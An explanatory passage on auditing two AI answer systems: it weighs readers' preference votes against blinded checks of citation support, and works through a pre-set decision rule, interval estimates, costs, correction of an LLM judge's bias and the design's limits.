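1. Collect both systems' answers to 200 questions. A different rater votes on each pair, with ties allowed, and sees the titles and links that a user would see.
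2. Choose 40 of the 200 pairs at random. From each answer in these pairs, choose five factual claims at random.
3. Have checkers open the cited pages and mark each claim as fully supported or not. They don't know the votes or which system wrote the answer. A claim without a citation counts as unsupported. If a page won't open, they replace the claim and report how often this happened.
4. Before seeing any results, write down what to do if readers prefer one system and the other has better citations.

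The team might decide that the preferred system can have up to five percentage points fewer supported claims than its rival. The rule then depends on the 95% interval for the gap between them:

| Interval for the gap (preferred system minus rival) | Decision |
|---|---|
| Entirely above −5 points | Choose the preferred system |
| Entirely below −5 points | Choose its rival |
| Includes −5 points | Check another 40 pairs; if the interval still includes −5, choose the rival |

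The five-point limit is a value judgement about how many extra unsupported claims are acceptable in return for answers people like. Setting it in advance stops the team from picking a limit that lets its favourite system win. If the votes don't show a clear preference, the team chooses the system with the better citations.

Suppose A wins 112 comparisons, loses 72 and ties 16. Counting ties as half a win, it scores 60%, with a 95% interval from 53.5% to 66.5%, so readers clearly prefer A. But the checkers find support for only 140 of A's 200 claims (70%), compared with 164 of B's (82%), a gap of −12 percentage points.

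Five claims from the same answer aren't independent, so the team calculates the gap for each question and estimates the standard error from the spread of those 40 gaps. If their standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is 30/√40, or 4.7 points. The 95% interval runs from −21.3 to −2.7. It includes −5, so the team checks another 40 pairs. If the average gap and the spread stay the same, the interval narrows to −18.6 to −5.4, and the team chooses B despite A's 60% win rate. Because the team may calculate the interval twice, the chance that at least one interval misses the true gap could be as high as 10%.

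At two minutes per claim, the first 400 checks would take about 13 hours. The 200 votes would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each, so the audit would add roughly 40% to the work, or 80% if the team needs the second batch.

An LLM judge could extend the audit to all 200 pairs, but the team would have to correct its pass rates. Suppose that on the first 40 pairs, human checkers pass 70% of A's claims and 82% of B's, while the judge passes 90% and 92%. The judge has shrunk the gap from 12 points to two by overrating A more than B. To correct for this, the team would subtract 20 points from the judge's pass rate for A and 10 from its pass rate for B.

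The audit provides little evidence about any single pair of answers. If each of B's claims has an 82% chance of being supported and each of A's has a 70% chance, five claims sampled from each answer will show B ahead only 53% of the time, a tie 27% of the time, and A ahead 20% of the time. The team should use the audit to choose between systems, not to overturn individual votes.

Sampling can also miss rare faults. If one in 50 of A's answers contains an invented source, there is a 45% chance that none of the first 40 will have one. Even if one does, the five claims sampled from it may not include the one that cites the invented source. Software that tests every link in all 400 answers would catch many of these cases at almost no cost.

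This design also cannot show whether the supported claims are true or whether the sources are one-sided. The team would need a rubric or an expert to judge that, perhaps for the same 40 questions.

Finally, the design can't show whether citations influenced the votes. A might have won because its answers were clearer, with its weak citations making no difference. To find out, the team could show source passages to a random half of the raters. But with only 100 votes in each half, the team would have a good chance of detecting only a change of about 19 points or more in A's win rate.
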